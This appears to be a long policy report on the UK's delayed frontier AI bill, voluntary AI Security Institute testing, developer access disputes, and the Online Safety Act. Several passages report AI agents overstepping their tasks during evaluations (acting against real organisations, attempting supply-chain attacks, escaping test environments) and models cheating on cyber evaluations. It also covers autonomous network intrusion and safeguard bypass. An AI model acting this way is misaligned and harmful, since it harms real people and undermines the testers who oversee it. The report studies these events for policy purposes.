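A British law on frontier AI would apply mainly to American companies, and Donald Trump's administration has objected to European regulation of them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance criticised "excessive regulation", according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Ministers who wanted good relations with Washington therefore had a reason to delay the bill. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, a commentary from Queen Mary University of London, links the delay to a wider effort to avoid American tariffs.

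Several publications linked the bill's first delay to the United States. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* says fears of an American backlash had held it up repeatedly. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* attributes the news of the delay to three Labour sources. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI Bill to align with the US* (2025) describes alignment only as a possible motive. Much of the evidence in these accounts comes from the same Guardian report, which relied on anonymous sources, so they are not fully independent.

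At the February 2025 hearing, the Labour MP Jon Pearce asked Vallance whether Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting of the British bill. Vallance answered that "there is no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what one might look like. He did not say whether the repeal had influenced those discussions. His answer suggests that the government had not worked out what the bill would contain three months after Kyle's promise, which would be a simpler reason for missing the original date.

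The Paris summit is weaker evidence that Britain was following America than some observers thought. Both countries refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which 60 national governments supported, but the Law Gazette reports that they seem to have had opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the statement was too vague on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, whereas Vance warned against too much regulation.

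American pressure also cannot explain why the bill was missing from the July 2024 King's Speech, when Biden was still president. On 6 November 2024, the day after the election that returned Trump to power, Kyle pledged to legislate, so the prospect of a Trump administration did not stop him at first.

By 2026 it was less clear what alignment with Washington would require. In a Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, a peer said the Trump administration had just issued an executive order compelling developers to submit new frontier models for review. If this is right, a British testing duty would resemble American policy, and ministers can no longer assume that Washington opposes compulsory review in principle. The administration might still object to a foreign government testing American models.

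### Growth and investment

Labour came to office promising economic growth, and ministers hoped AI would provide some of it. In January 2025 the government endorsed all 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* explains that Clifford, concerned that regulators might hold AI back, wanted them to promote innovation and suggested a more centralised system if they did not. New duties on developers would have conflicted with that aim. City AM reported soon afterwards that ministers were reluctant to take steps that might discourage investment, particularly by American technology firms.

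The same priority shaped later policy. In January 2026, ministers wrote to regulators asking for plans to enable "safe AI-powered innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, who gave evidence on human rights the next month, had the official title of Minister for AI Opportunities (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights later concluded that the government had focused on the growth benefits of AI, but acknowledged that the government had taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security.

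Labour's focus on growth may explain why ministers always had a reason to wait, but not why they waited at particular moments, because growth was already the party's priority when it promised the law. Kyle's narrow bill would have placed no new duties on a hospital buying an AI tool or a start-up selling one. Investors might still have taken any AI law as a sign of more to come, but ministers already knew that in 2024.

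*From Turing to Tomorrow*, another GovAI publication, treats growth and lower risk as competing aims and proposes a flexible regulator to manage both. The BIST Committee thinks the two aims conflict less than that. It cites estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argues that the country will gain the full benefit only if people and businesses trust the technology. Recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments had damaged that trust, so the committee thinks safety rules could support growth.

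The government has also been willing to spend money on safety. The Prime Minister's Office says the 2026 Budget provided another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers concerned about investment would choose to pay for testing and defence with public money rather than impose duties on companies.

### The copyright dispute

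Copyright became part of the AI bill because of an argument over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with the use of data in business and public services. While that bill was going through Parliament, the government was consulting on whether to let AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Ministers had said they preferred this approach, which angered musicians, writers and other creators. Peers responded by adding a clause to the data bill that would have made AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons removed it, and the Lords put a similar one back.

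On 22 May 2025 Kyle asked MPs to reject the latest version of the amendment, after they had twice removed similar ones. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), he said he regretted that the consultation and the bill had collided, and accepted that an opt-out would not bring the two sides together. He opposed settling the matter with one amendment to an unrelated bill. He said creators and AI companies needed a "comprehensive" set of measures, and promised to propose legislation as soon as he could. A Labour MP, Bayo Alaba, asked when the government would introduce "the promised AI and IP Bill" (IP stands for intellectual property).

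Kyle's position let ministers defend the data bill by telling critics that a better law was coming, but it also obliged them to deliver one. Polly Billington, another Labour MP, suggested, as a compromise, that the data bill give ministers reserve powers to require transparency later. Kyle refused, partly because his successors might use such powers in very different ways. The Conservative Sir John Whittingdale warned that more working groups and consultations would mean waiting another few years for a law.

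Parliament agreed the data bill on 11 June 2025, after the two Houses had sent it back and forth for five weeks, but the copyright dispute was no closer to being resolved. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* reports that the peers' transparency amendments failed, although the government had to produce an economic impact assessment within nine months. Pinsent Masons gives 18 March 2026 as the deadline for a substantive update.

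The two sides had little common ground. A member of a parliamentary committee told ministers that the government's December 2025 progress statement showed the overwhelming majority of consultation respondents wanted AI companies to pay for training data. Very few supported a new copyright exception for AI training, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reports that Google feared that listing its training data would reveal trade secrets, and that the trade body techUK warned that disclosure rules could deter international investment.

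There is strong public evidence that the copyright dispute delayed the bill, unlike the evidence for American pressure. Kyle set out his reasoning in the Commons, and in November 2025 Baroness Lloyd told peers it would be premature to decide on AI legislation before the copyright talks ended. But the dispute does not explain the delay of February 2025, when the bill was still narrow. As late as April 2025, Vallance said the law would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, systems more advanced than any that existed, and would exclude areas that existing regulators covered (Hersey, 2025, *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*). A bill with that scope would have left copyright out.

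Ministers could have separated the subjects again. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from a think tank close to Labour's previous government, discussed leaving some questions, such as a new frontier regulator, to a second bill, provided ministers gave a clear timetable for it. Kyle argued that he needed to deal with the issues together. That was a reasonable argument for covering transparency, licensing and payment in a single copyright law, but a much weaker one for making frontier testing wait for the same law, because AISI can test a model for dangerous capabilities without knowing whether its developer paid for the training data.

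### Does copyright law already ban frontier models?

Narayan was partly right to claim at the Labour conference that copyright law already makes it illegal to train a frontier language model in Britain. In the May 2025 debate Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, said that training generative AI commercially on British copyright work was illegal in the UK. Kyle replied that existing copyright law was "very certain", though unfit for purpose. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* explains that frontier models need billions of inputs, many of them copyright works. A developer would find it extremely difficult to get permission for all of them.

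But a company with enough money and licences could lawfully build a frontier model in Britain. Buyers, the lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law, told Breese that a developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and that the real obstacle is the cost of obtaining rights over such large datasets.

The courts have not settled how copyright law applies to training either. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing said Getty Images' case against Stability AI was the closest British courts had come to testing it. Getty, which licenses photographs, alleged that Stability had copied its images to train an image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in Britain, and it dropped that part of the claim, so the court never ruled on it.

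Copyright would be a poor safety law even if Narayan had described it correctly. It protects the owners of creative work, who can accept payment for its use and have no duty to check whether a model could help someone attack a power station. His claim also doesn't explain the delay, because the same copyright rules were in force when Labour promised the frontier bill, and in 2025 Parliament rejected amendments that would have strengthened them.

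### Changes of minister and department

A bill needs a minister who will argue for it in cabinet and officials who know what it is meant to do. The frontier AI bill lost Kyle in September 2025, then his successor Liz Kendall and their whole department in July 2026. Less than four months before he moved to another job, Kyle had personally promised MPs in the copyright debate that he would resolve the dispute, and had asked them to trust him to lead the process.

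However, both of the publicly reported delays in 2025 happened while Kyle was technology secretary. DSIT was abolished after the 2026 King's Speech, so its abolition cannot have caused the bill's omission from the speech. Some ministers below the top posts also stayed on. The Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) lists Vallance, who had described the original bill to peers, as a minister in the department in March 2026. Narayan kept the AI brief under Burnham and was promoted from junior minister to minister of state.

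The change of AI minister is unlikely to explain the delay, because the new minister, Narayan, also appears to worry about frontier risks. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, said he had discussed extreme risks with Narayan, including loss of control over AI systems. He told Transformer, in *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, that Narayan was "concerned, open-minded" and wanted to spend time with experts. In February 2026 Narayan said the government would act where evidence showed that further measures were needed.

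Turnover in government probably did more to stop the bill coming back than to delay it in the first place. If the Guardian was right that Keir Starmer's ministers had begun private work on compulsory testing, the change of prime minister ended it. Burnham's government also had to decide who was responsible for technology policy before it could prepare a law. But within three months it proposed new powers over AI companies in the cyber security bill, so administrative disruption alone had not made legislation impossible.

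### Waiting for an international agreement

Vallance doubted the value of acting alone even when a bill was still government policy. At the February 2025 hearing he said it was "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely bespoke regulation, because AI was a global field. He said countries often begin with different rules but need to harmonise them quite quickly so that companies can develop international products. If several large economies imposed the same duty, a developer could not easily avoid it by leaving one of them, so an agreement would also reduce the risk to access that Reynolds described.

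Burnham gave this approach a definite plan on 30 November 2026. Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister’s Office, the compact would rest on four guardrails:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
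- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham told Byrne that the independent experts could work inside the AI companies. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain would take over the presidency. In the meantime, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them optional help from AISI with evaluation.

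An international compact could take too long to agree. AISI had told Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. A compact would also need support from governments with very different interests, including those of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Even then, countries would probably need domestic laws to make companies comply.

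Burnham was asking other countries to agree to guardrails, several of which British law did not yet require. Less than two weeks earlier, the BIST Committee had called for independent verification and compulsory incident reporting, and Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed the committee's report.

Supporters of legislation see no need to choose between domestic law and international agreement. The committee recommends both domestic powers and a convention on AI safety because it thinks each has limits without the other. The backers of the private member's bill to ban superintelligence also intended it as a first step toward international rules. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in September that the government would not support that bill but was exploring narrower measures. A government that passed its own law could show other countries how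 the duties worked. Reynolds would answer that the UK might lose the models while it waited for other countries to follow.

### Which explanation fits which delay?

| Explanation | Delay it fits best | Main reason for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Trump administration | February 2025 | Labour sources gave it as the reason at the time |
| The copyright dispute | June 2025 and the months after | Kyle promised a comprehensive law, and Lloyd later said ministers were waiting for the copyright talks |
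| Growth and investment | The May 2026 King's Speech | The speech offered companies a sandbox and placed no duties on developers |
| Changes of minister and department | The failure to revive the bill in summer 2026 | A new prime minister took over, and the department responsible for AI disappeared |
| Preference for international agreement | Autumn 2026 | Burnham put his main effort into the G20 |
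| Access to foreign models | Reynolds's refusal in December 2026 | He made the argument himself |

The explanations best fit the delay in June 2025, when ministers told Parliament why they wanted to deal with copyright in a larger law. They fit the bill's absence from the 2026 King's Speech least well. By then the government had passed its deadline for reporting on copyright, and Lloyd's defence of regulation by sector did not explain why there was still no frontier law. The emphasis on growth is consistent with the speech, but no minister publicly gave it as the reason for leaving the bill out.

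Reynolds's argument may have influenced earlier decisions in private, since Vallance had already told a hearing in February 2025 that he was worried about the UK acting alone. But he still promised a frontier bill at that hearing, so dependence on foreign developers was not enough, at that point, to make the government give up the law.

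## What does voluntary testing deliver, and what happens when a developer declines?

Without a frontier AI law, the British government can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. AISI has learned a good deal this way. In November 2026, it found that an OpenAI model could break into a well-secured simulated company network without human help. But a developer that declines can release its model anyway. In September 2026, AISI reportedly had no early access to four new American models, and ministers had to negotiate to get that access back.

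### From the Bletchley summit to a security institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Several companies promised at the summit to let governments evaluate their models, as the trade body techUK (2024) noted. Parliament never gave this political commitment legal force.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, UK ministers argued that the state needed its own testers because only governments had the very sensitive knowledge required to evaluate some national security risks. If the relevant facts are secret, a company may struggle to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. Ministers also wanted evidence for later policy.

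By February 2024 the AI Security Institute had begun testing models before their release, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its dated list of publications. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two bodies then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and announced these evaluations in November and December.

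At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies on how they would handle severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 had not. A company could also publish a policy without sending every new model to AISI.

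AISI therefore relies on arrangements with individual developers. In September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaborations. That December it expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a memorandum of understanding on research. In May 2026 it began a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

Peter Kyle changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. He wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security, including weapons and cyber attacks, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its work still extends beyond people misusing AI. In a letter to Parliament that year, Kyle cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might also come from the models themselves, and the institute has since tested whether models would sabotage safety research.

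The institute has more money than any other state body that routinely tests frontier models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear how much of the £500 million in the 2026 Budget will reach the institute, because that sum must also pay for other kinds of protection.

### What the institute tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that it focuses on models likely to match or surpass the best available. It tests them before and after launch. Some tests measure what a model can do when unrestricted, for instance in biology or hacking. Others measure how hard it is to bypass the safeguards meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

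The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat the newer one's safeguards for certain malicious requests. But it also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Models had also become up to 90% better than human experts at helping people solve problems in laboratory experiments. Stronger safeguards therefore matter more than they used to, because a person who gets past them gets more capable help.

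The tests are also hard to design. In July 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester cannot simply trust the score. It had also found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low limit on computing power can make a model look safer than it would be in the hands of a well-funded attacker.

AISI can test some models without the developer's permission. Like anyone else, it can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or buy access to a model on general sale. It needs the developer's cooperation to get access to a closed model before launch, or to a version without its safeguards.

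Pre-release testing gives only a short advance warning. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model before release, defenders may have only a few months before a model with a similar ability is free to download.

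### The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows what the voluntary arrangement can produce. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network. AISI gives a model a goal within the network and measures whether it succeeds without human help, how long it takes and what the computing costs.

AISI needed a new range because the old ones were becoming too easy for models. In April 2026 it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over earlier ones. Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. But the network had weak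 defences, and its designers had deliberately included a route to success.

The new range, called Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design.

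OpenAI then gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that it had not yet released, with the cyber safeguards switched off. AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November. The institute also ran two older OpenAI models on the range:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

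GPT-6.2 Astra completed the fastest run in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50. The typical time and cost had both fallen by more than half since GPT-6 Astra. AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

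The test had important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might notice an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run. The results do not describe the public version, which has its safeguards on. They are better evidence of what an attacker could gain by defeating the safeguards or obtaining an unprotected copy.

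The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with a technical report. This was more open than its early practice. In 2024 techUK wrote that the institute would keep detailed results and methods private so that nobody could manipulate its tests. Based on the new findings, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

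OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its test results. At launch, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability on its own scale, and AISI said its results supported that rating. It is hard to tell whether the British tests changed the release. They ended only days before the launch, which left OpenAI little time to redesign its safeguards. The public still benefited, because a government body had checked a company's account of its own product and defenders had figures they could act on.

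### An accident during AISI's own tests

Testing dangerous models also creates risks. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to go beyond their task. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services that the target relies on.

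The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the incident and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, though some security work remained. If the law gave AISI access to more models, it would do more of this hazardous work and would need enough people and secure equipment to do it safely.

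### What AISI cannot make a developer do

AISI has no statute of its own. It therefore has no legal power to:

- obtain a model that a developer will not provide;
- require a developer to disclose incidents, internal documents or the results of its own tests;
- insist on publishing a finding when the developer objects;
- delay or stop a release, whatever the tests show.

AISI also faces a less obvious limit on what it can publish. Its agreements with developers are not legally enforceable, so they may not strictly bind AISI either. But it receives confidential information from companies whose cooperation it will need for the next model. Developers know that AISI could lose early access to several later systems if it has a public dispute over one report.

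If AISI found that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell the developer and warn ministers, and the government could then put pressure on the company privately or publicly. These steps might work on a company that cares about its reputation or wants government contracts, but they would do little to stop a developer determined to launch.

### The directors' letter to the prime minister

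On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to warn Andy Burnham that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that if development continued on its present path, AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it, and that serious harm could follow. Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day, and Byrne published a transcript.

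They were also unsure whether AI systems would ever develop stronger successors without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The directors were therefore describing a serious possibility rather than predicting that control would fail.

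AISI's measurements give reason for concern. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. Over a year, doubling every eight months makes the tasks nearly three times as long, while doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long.

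Safety work also takes time, and the primer explains that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test protections. AISI ran into the measurement problem with the Zero Energy range, which took five months to build, longer than the doubling time. The models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI can still use the range to compare their speed and cost, but it will need harder tests to find the limits of what they can do.

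Voluntary testing has limits even when every developer cooperates. AISI can find a dangerous ability in a model after a few days of testing, but it cannot promise that any safeguard will hold, and it has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested. A legal right to test would guarantee AISI the chance to examine models, but it would not solve that technical problem.

### Early disputes over access

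Complaints about access began within months of the Bletchley summit. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported shortly before the July 2024 election that some developers had not given the institute access for pre-release testing. The MPs considered this a breach of the Bletchley agreement. They wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused and publish their reasons.

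Naming a company is a mild penalty, but ministers could impose it without a new law. Access had improved, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, by the end of the year, when AISI and its American counterpart announced their joint tests.

Google faced a different complaint in 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published a safety report only some weeks later. In August, 60 MPs and peers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google said it was keeping its promises. The dispute was mostly about how soon a developer must publish safety information, and both sides could claim that the commitments supported them. AISI and Google DeepMind announced their expanded partnership less than four months after the letter.

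### The lapse of September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Kelly, citing the Financial Times, says similar American organisations did get access. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that British officials feared reviews of frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington".

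Mythos 5.1 was a particularly important model to miss because it had relaxed safeguards and AISI could not buy access after the launch, as it could with a public product. Anthropic offered it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models to secure software. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own accident, so it would have had to postpone those anyway. But the pause does not explain why Anthropic withheld the model, since AISI also tests for other dangers.

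On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that Washington had applied the same policy to every new frontier model.

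The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing American models before launch. Perhaps American officials had always tested first and had previously finished early enough for AISI to run its own tests before launch. It is also unclear whether Washington was behind the decision not to submit Mythos 5.1. The first reports said that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, and the White House request became public two weeks later. Anthropic may have opted out of the voluntary scheme on its own in early September, or it may already have been doing what the US government wanted, in which case the problem was between the British and American governments.

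AISI could still do useful work on the models it already had. On 28 September, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But it had lost the chance to examine the companies' newest models before their launch.

### The access restored in October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this, according to Stan. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change himself. He gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

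Narayan, the minister who had restored Britain's access, was "very confident" that the country would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he would not guarantee it, answering that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The arrangement worked for OpenAI at least once, since AISI was testing an unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra within a month. The government has been less specific about Anthropic. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written parliamentary question and answer, the foreign office minister Chris Elmore said on 3 December that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and other developers, and that it was still testing the most capable models before release. He did not name the models or say whether AISI now has access to all of them.

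### Anthropic and the unredacted METR report

The latest refusal concerned a report rather than a model. Anthropic had let METR examine internal data to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, but METR's published report had passages removed at Anthropic's request. On 27 November Liam Byrne asked the company about the redactions on behalf of the BIST Committee.

On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report. She wrote that the redacted passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

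Her letter also shows why the committee wanted the evidence. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Anthropic broadly agreed. AISI's directors had warned Burnham about the same development a few days earlier. Nobody can measure it by testing a finished model alone, because an outsider also needs to know how the company works and how much of the research its AI systems do.

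Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic could share the information with a committee in confidence and still keep it from competitors. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's concern is a reasonable ground for not publishing the details, because a rival could use them to speed up its own work and make the race more dangerous. It is a weaker reason for refusing to give the committee a confidential copy, unless the company doubts that the committee can keep it secret. Anthropic had also voluntarily opened its records to METR; otherwise, neither the committee nor the public would have had even the redacted findings.

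### A lapse without penalty and a repair without law

Supporters of legislation can point out that the companies faced no consequences in September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on schedule and paid no fine. AISI depended on ministers to regain access, which took almost six weeks. During that time, four models came out that it had reportedly not examined first. The scheme works only while the companies and the White House both approve, so it is least reliable when a model is sensitive enough for either of them to want to keep it private.

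Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can answer that it recovered quickly. Ministers restored access without a statute, a court case or a lasting quarrel with Washington. A month later, OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased model with its safeguards off. AISI has also tested the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own systems, which is more cooperation than a company doing only the legal minimum might offer. There is no public evidence that anyone in Britain was harmed because AISI missed the September launches, and American officials were examining at least some of the models.

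The October repair is good evidence that cooperation can survive a dispute, but weaker evidence that Britain can rely on it, because Narayan was careful not to promise that. The companies had little reason to resist once Washington changed its position. Nobody has yet seen how the scheme would cope if a developer expected AISI's findings to delay a profitable launch, which is when a legal power would matter most.

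Britain may also have less to offer developers than it did in 2023, when AISI was one of very few government bodies able to test frontier models. Stan notes that the United States now has its own checks, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release. AISI still has unusual experience and close links with British intelligence, but American companies need it less now that they can get a government evaluation at home.

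### Could a British law have overcome the White House request?

A British testing duty might have changed the companies' decision in September, because the White House reportedly made a request rather than an order. OpenAI and Anthropic could have replied that British law required them to submit their models before selling them in Britain. They might still have preferred to please Washington and launch later in Britain, but they would have lost British sales in the meantime, whereas the voluntary scheme let them decline without penalty.

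A binding American order, like the temporary export controls on Fable and Mythos in June 2026, would be much harder to overcome. If the US government ordered an American company not to share an unreleased model, a British statute could not override that order. The company would have to break American law or stay out of the British market, and it would almost certainly stay out.

Parliament could still forbid the sale of an untested model in Britain. American officials would then test first and AISI second, so AISI could examine a model before its British launch, but British customers would have to wait until both had finished. Such a rule would have less effect on a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. It might apply to any British partners, but it could not stop an organisation abroad from using the model or a criminal from stealing it.

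A firmer agreement between Britain and the United States would address the problem more directly, since it could settle who tests first and how long each may take. The two governments had already agreed in April 2024 to share access to models, and their institutes published a joint evaluation of the Kimi K3 model in July 2026, two months before the White House made its request.

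## How did the Online Safety Act become law, and how much AI does it cover?

The Online Safety Act began as a white paper in April 2019 and became law on 26 October 2023. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the rules on illegal content or child safety. The Act covers AI products that work like a social network, a search engine or a pornography site, but it leaves out many chatbots that talk to one user at a time. In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers the power to extend the Act to those chatbots, but they have not yet used it. The Act places no duties on developers that are training or testing frontier models.

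### Four and a half years from white paper to Act

Theresa May's government published the Online Harms White Paper when Sir Jeremy Wright was culture secretary. Years later, he described the main design choice to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Ministers could have listed what platforms must and must not do, but Wright thought the list would be out of date almost as soon as they finished it. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and her collaborator Will Perrin persuaded him to choose a duty of care instead. This requires a company to look for the risks its own service creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them, much as an employer does in a factory.

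Boris Johnson's government published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, and a committee of MPs and peers, chaired by the Conservative Damian Collins, examined it for the rest of the year. Ministers introduced the bill in March 2022. That July they took it off the Commons timetable partway through its report stage, because Johnson had resigned and his party was choosing a new leader. MPs returned to it in December, and the Lords then spent much of 2023 debating it.

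Changes of minister slowed the legislation. Britain had four prime ministers between the white paper and royal assent, and five culture secretaries were responsible for it before it moved to the new technology department, DSIT, in early 2023.

### Why the bill survived

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from an act of self-harm in November 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father, Ian Russell, began speaking publicly about her death in early 2019 and became one of the best-known campaigners for the Online Safety Act. Executives from Meta and Pinterest gave evidence at her inquest in September 2022. The coroner found that online content had contributed to her death.

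The inquest ended while the bill was still off the timetable and its critics wanted the new government to cut it down. Campaigners could now cite a named child and a coroner's finding about the products she had used. Nobody can know whether the bill would have survived without the inquest. That autumn, ministers kept the duties to protect children and dropped the more disputed duties concerning adults.

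Children's charities had pressed for the law from the start. The NSPCC campaigned for a statutory duty of care, and Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's charity 5Rights, sat on Collins's committee and then worked on the bill in the Lords. Support also crossed party lines. Labour mostly complained that the bill was too weak, so ministers had little to fear from the opposition. In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs backed an amendment to make senior managers criminally liable for some failures to protect children, and the government gave way.

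Ministers could also use an existing regulator, Ofcom. It had regulated broadcasting and telecoms since 2003 and already knew how to consult an industry, investigate companies and impose fines. Choosing Ofcom meant the government did not have to design a new body.

### What ministers gave up

The 2022 bill would also have covered material that was legal but harmful to adults, such as some kinds of abuse. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risks from this material and state in their terms of service how they treated it. They could have chosen to leave it up, but opponents, many of them Conservatives, feared that companies would delete lawful speech to stay out of trouble.

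Michelle Donelan, the culture secretary, removed these duties in November 2022. The largest platforms would instead have to apply their own terms of service consistently and offer adults tools to filter certain kinds of content. This left adults with less protection than the earlier bill had offered. Parliament restored some of that protection by making it a crime to encourage serious self-harm, which made such material illegal content.

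### How the Act works

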